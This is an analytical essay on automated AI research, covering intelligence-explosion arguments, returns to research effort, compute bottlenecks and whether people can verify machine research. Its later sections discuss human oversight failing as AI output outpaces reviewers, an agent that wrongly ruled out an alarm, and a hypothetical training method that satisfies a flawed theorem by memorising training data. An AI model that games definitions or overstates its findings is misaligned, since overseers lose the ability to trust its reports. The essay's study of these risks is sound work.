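Some AI theory is already mathematics of this kind, and the 3SUM paper changes one result about attention. Van den Brand, Song and Zhou had devised a way to keep the output of attention up to date as its inputs change, and had argued, assuming a certain hypothesis, that nobody could do much better. Alman and Vassilevska Williams have now refuted that hypothesis for part of the range it covered, so in that part researchers no longer have a good reason to think the method can't be much improved. An AI system's discovery has thus already undermined a result in AI theory, although the system was looking for something else.

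AI systems could probably do the same for many other precisely stated questions about algorithms for training and running models. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. But Williams considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

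The hardest questions in AI theory have not been stated precisely. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and by 2026 Mathlib contained a formal version that a computer could compare with Alpöge's theorem. Nobody has written an equivalent statement for the question of why large neural networks work so well on examples they haven't seen. To write one, a theorist has to decide what "well" means, which networks and data to consider, and which details to ignore. If those choices are poor, the resulting theorem can be correct without explaining why the networks work.

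Researchers have run into this problem before. A traditional kind of theorem limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. Roughly, the difference in error rate is at most

√(*d* / *m*)

where *d* measures how flexible the model is, often about the number of its adjustable numbers, and *m* is the number of training examples. For a network with a million adjustable numbers and 50,000 photographs, this gives √20, or about 4.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem allows the network to get every new photograph wrong. Real networks of that size often label most of them correctly. A proof checker would accept the theorem, but only an experiment shows that it misses whatever makes these networks work.

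Theories of AI therefore need valid proofs and assumptions that hold closely enough in real networks. The assumptions behind Kimi K3's more precise version of Muon did not hold closely enough, so it looked better in theory but not in training. Choosing good assumptions also takes research judgement, and the agents that have tried open-ended AI research have mostly shown too little of it.

The 3SUM session is a small piece of evidence that this could change. Claude was told to improve some cryptographic schemes, and it found a much more important question underneath them. But it could tell at once that the answer would matter because people had spent decades mapping how the problems in that field relate to one another, and the theory of neural networks has no such map.

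Human theorists haven't got very far with these questions either, so an AI system might need less to overtake them than it needed for the Riemann hypothesis. A convincing result would be a theory, proposed by an AI system, that predicts better than experts can which new training methods will keep working as models grow. Theorists could then test the theory on new training runs.

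## What would still limit an AI researcher that reasons better than people?

An AI system that reasoned better than any person would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and people might not be able to tell its discoveries from its mistakes. How much these limits matter depends partly on how quickly such a system could improve itself.

### Why human level might not last

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines would not stay at the human level. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher Toby Ord, who quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), notes that Good implicitly assumed each machine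 could design the next.

David Chalmers's 2010 version spells out that repetition and starts from a smaller achievement, a system slightly better than people at designing AI. Because this system is a better designer than the people who built it, it should be able to improve on itself by at least as large a margin as they improved on themselves. Its successor could then do the same. Unless something interrupts the series, it eventually reaches a system as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

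The argument assumes that a gain in ability brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Improvements may get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. If the first system improves on people by 10%, the second on the first by 5%, the third by 2.5% and so on, every system builds a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than people. Systems may also improve at something other than what design requires. A model could become much better at proofs, for example, without getting any better at choosing experiments. And the people who built today's systems relied on a supply of compute that grew every year, as well as on their ability. A slightly better designer with a fixed supply might not repeat their success.

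*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of work on recursive self-improvement, warns that gains over a few rounds of self-improvement don't imply that progress will keep accelerating.

### How fast improvements get harder to find

Economists can express Chalmers's premise as a number, the returns to research effort (*r*). This is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency doubles when a model needs half as much compute to perform equally well.

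Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays the same. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2 / 2^(1/*r*), which is 2^(1 − 1/*r*).

| *r* | Pace of progress after each doubling | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before |
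|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 times | 2.00 times |
| 0.8 | 0.84 times | 1.19 times |
| 1 | Unchanged | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.12 times | 0.89 times |
| 1.5 | 1.26 times | 0.79 times |
| 1.9 | 1.39 times | 0.72 times |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the tenth takes about 17 days at *r* = 1.5 and about 21 months at *r* = 0.8.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* by comparing how fast software improved in three subfields of AI with how many papers researchers published. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% ranges are wide, running from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and extending below 1 for both computer vision and reinforcement learning, in one case to 0.38.

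Counting papers is also a poor way to measure effort. Language models use residual connections, an idea inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers misses. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried OpenAI's staff numbers and compute spending. On those figures, research inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts *r* at about 0.96. But this measure leaves out everyone outside the company.

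In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out what the higher estimates would mean. They assumed that AI does all the research, that nothing else slows it down, and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

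In their calculation, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If it exactly doubled the pace and *r* stayed at the average of about 1.4, the tenfold speedup would take just under two years. The conclusion therefore still holds under this changed assumption, but it would not hold if *r* were below 1.

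AI doesn't do all the research yet, but its progress could already be self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that it would be if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff were right that Claude had since made them four times as productive, the average gain was about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. But the gain per point may have risen recently. If productivity went from twice to four times its old level over the last four points, each of those points added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining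 acceleration soon.

### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers would be plentiful, but computing power for their experiments would be much scarcer. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10¹³ word fragments a day, and that an agent uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day. That is enough to do the daily work of 20 million people, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. If 20 million automated researchers shared the 700,000 chips at New Carlisle, each would get about 50 minutes a day on one chip for experiments, and only if no chips were needed to run the researchers.

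How much a shortage of experiments would limit such a researcher depends on how well extra thought can replace them. A better reasoner might design one experiment that replaces ten. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, research needs thought and experiments in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so extra researchers add nothing without more experiments. At 1 or above, enough thought can make up for any shortage of experiments. Between 0 and 1, if the two inputs have equal weight and the supply of compute is fixed, even unlimited researchers can speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

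| σ | Largest possible speedup from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 0.9 | About 500 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

(At σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project in which AI speeds up half the work.)

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a limit of this kind in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They think runaway software progress would be about as likely as not if it needed only researchers' effort, but they consider it unlikely because it probably needs experiments too. They point out that, of all software fields, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each roughly three to four times a year. They also cite an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If σ were the same for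 AI research, an acceleration would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and manufacturing may be a poor guide to it.

Small differences in σ also matter a lot. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought calculates that under one standard version of the formula, equivalent to a σ of 0.83, unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. Research could therefore hit a compute bottleneck and still be far faster than it is now.

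In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should respond by buying far more of it per employee. The four companies did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

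But researchers may need to experiment on models close in size to the largest ones. Those models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

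Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. According to a later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time, but an error in the ratio would not affect it if the ratio stayed constant.

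More efficient software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. That would remove the shortage if researchers could keep testing ideas on models no better than today's. It wouldn't help if experiments had to keep up with the best models, because the same efficiency gains would make those models better too.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and the Muon optimiser succeeded in a contest that used small models and later in large ones. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements to pretraining have raised efficiency by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales and only 1.5 times at small ones. Small experiments can miss ideas that help mainly in large models, though those ideas would also be less useful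 to a company whose compute had stopped growing. Developers may have found so many of these ideas because they expected more compute every year, in which case they might find different ones if their compute stopped growing.

Better reasoning could help most by producing a theory that predicts which methods keep working at larger scales. A company with that theory could skip many large experiments.

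Without such a theory, the estimates of *r* may be much too high. Ho and Whitfill point out that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input at a leading company. Even in the intermediate case of σ = 1, automation would increase only the remaining third, so the effective *r* would be a third of the estimate. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow with every doubling. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves this out, so the tenfold speedup assumes that compute matters little.

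### Training time and the room for improvement

If *r* stays above 1, infinitely many doublings would happen in a finite time, which is impossible. At *r* = 1.5, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, they would all fit into about 22 months. Ord thinks models with this result neglect the generation time, the time each system takes to produce the next. Unless it shrinks towards zero, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and he shows that no amount of improvement per generation can make up for this.

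Ord illustrates the point with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If machines take two years to double the speed of computers, the faster machines need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, speed eventually doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. That is still extraordinary, but it is steady exponential growth, and speed never becomes infinite. Ord expects AI progress to follow a similar pattern, accelerating while machines take over the work, continuing at a fast but steady rate, and finally leveling off.

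If each training run takes three months or more, AI can go through at most four generations a year. Developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by using more efficient software to finish training sooner. If training became 90 times as efficient, a three-month run would take a day, but only for a model of the same ability. A company that used the gain to train a better model would still wait months. Ord doubts that very short cycles can replace long ones. An agent might redesign its own tools in seconds, but without a new model it would probably run out of improvements quickly.

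Software efficiency has a limit, and nobody knows how far away it is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could still rise by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ after full automation. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year in effective compute, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. Ord adds that improvement could stop well short of the best possible mind, for example because neural networks or silicon chips have their own limits.

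### Data from outside the computer

A lack of data limits AI research less than it limits most sciences, because AI experiments run on computers. But developers also want models that are good at other subjects. To find out whether a new training method makes a model better at biology, an automated researcher may have to wait for laboratory results, because better reasoning doesn't make cells grow faster.

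Chan and colleagues also cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Developers usually get around both problems by letting models learn from their own attempts, which works well when a verifier can score those attempts. AI systems can also help build the tasks. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, one company employee said he had used internal AI tools to produce about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

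This could lead to very uneven progress. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI may accelerate at easily checked work, including mathematics and improving algorithms, while its other abilities advance more slowly. The effect on an automated AI researcher depends on whether research judgement is easily checked. If it needs slow feedback from large projects, the shortage of data would hold back AI research itself.

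### Tasks that resist automation

The calculations with *r* assume that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, they can become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that better technology both increases the research each unit of compute can do and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If only the first effect occurred, the tasks left to people would eventually limit how fast research could go. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take on new kinds of task as well as use compute more efficiently.

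AI may also be able to improve only some parts of a training system. Suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it could look like the start of an explosion while it lasts.

Rapid automation could overcome these obstacles. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which AI takes over both software and hardware research. In that model, fast enough automation can in principle produce explosive growth even though some tasks remain hard. But they say nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

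Erdil and Barnett argue that research takes much more than abstract reasoning, so they expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. Their main example is medical research, where they judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only 6 of 14 typical tasks. One of the other eight was handling toxic materials, which has no equivalent in AI research.

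So far, automation hasn't followed the order Erdil and Barnett predicted. Claude led about a quarter of the work at Anthropic by August 2026, while in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Erdil and Barnett's historical argument is stronger. Better programming languages and software libraries automated much of the coding in research long ago, but scientific progress didn't speed up dramatically. The remaining tasks, or the experiments, must have limited it.

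### Whether people could recognise better research than their own

Even if none of these limits stopped the machine, people would still have to decide which of its results to believe, so human-level reasoning might be a limit in this third sense.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with the prime factors of a large number. This is also true of a lot of AI research. For example, an engineer can time a new kernel and test its output without understanding why it is fast. People could therefore use research well beyond their own level whenever they can measure what they care about.

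Checking is not always easier, though. If an automated researcher reports that a method works only in the largest models, the obvious test is another training run that costs as much as the first. If it reports without proof that no method of a certain kind can work, a person may have to repeat the whole search to find out whether it missed something. The agent in the shadow evaluation that wrongly ruled out any internal alarm for TabPFN made this kind of claim, and an expert caught the error because the agent had tried so little. The same error would be harder to catch if the agent had been more thorough.

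Even good reviewers can accept more bad papers than good ones when good papers are rare. In the NeurIPS comparison that Lu and colleagues used, human reviewers accepted 17% of the papers they should have rejected. Suppose a machine writes 1,000 papers, 50 of which are good, and reviewers with this error rate accept all 50. They will also accept about 160 bad ones, so fewer than a quarter of the accepted papers will be good. Making papers cheaper to produce doesn't improve this proportion, so the machine has to get better at discarding its own bad work.

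The volume of work to review would also be a problem, as it already is for code at Anthropic. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would write about 10¹² word fragments a day, while 1,000 full-time human reviewers could read about 10⁸ words. The automated researchers would produce roughly 10,000 times more than the reviewers could read, and growth in computing power alone would increase that ratio to about a million in four years.

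This overstates the difficulty, because nobody needs to read everything. Claude's session on 3SUM ran to 16 million word fragments, but experts had to check only the algorithm it produced. The difficulty depends on how many conclusions people have to judge and how long each takes. AI systems could summarise the rest, but people would have to trust the summaries. Lermen points to evidence from other kinds of automation that people stop double-checking once a system has been right a few times.

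People may also become worse at checking AI systems' work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers who no longer write code or run experiments could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Toner and colleagues report that researchers already find it hard to understand everything that today's systems produce. On the other hand, agents leave much fuller records than people do, and researchers who don't have to write code have more time for review.

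People would have to choose between speed and confidence in the results. If they insist on understanding each result before the next project builds on it, research can go no faster than they can learn. If they don't, one undetected mistake could spoil a long series of later results.

### What a proof checker can settle

Formal proofs avoid much of this difficulty. A proof checker can confirm 17 million lines of reasoning that nobody has read, as one did for the Riemann hypothesis. People then have to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which may fit on a few pages, so human review hardly limits how far a machine can surpass people on this kind of result.

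But the checker can't verify that the theorem means what people think it means. Suppose an automated researcher proves that a new training method never increases a model's error. If the formal definition of "error" counts only the examples used in training, a method that makes the model memorise those examples could satisfy the theorem and still be useless on new ones. The proof would be valid because the mistake is in one line of the definition. Experts had examined the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude proved it, but a new theory of neural networks might come with hundreds of definitions that no person had seen.

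Testing whether a proof's assumptions hold in real networks also takes experiments, so an AI researcher would still need compute. People could come to understand its discoveries some time after it makes them, as they did with Claude's 3SUM algorithm and AlphaZero's chess ideas, at least while there are few enough discoveries to study.
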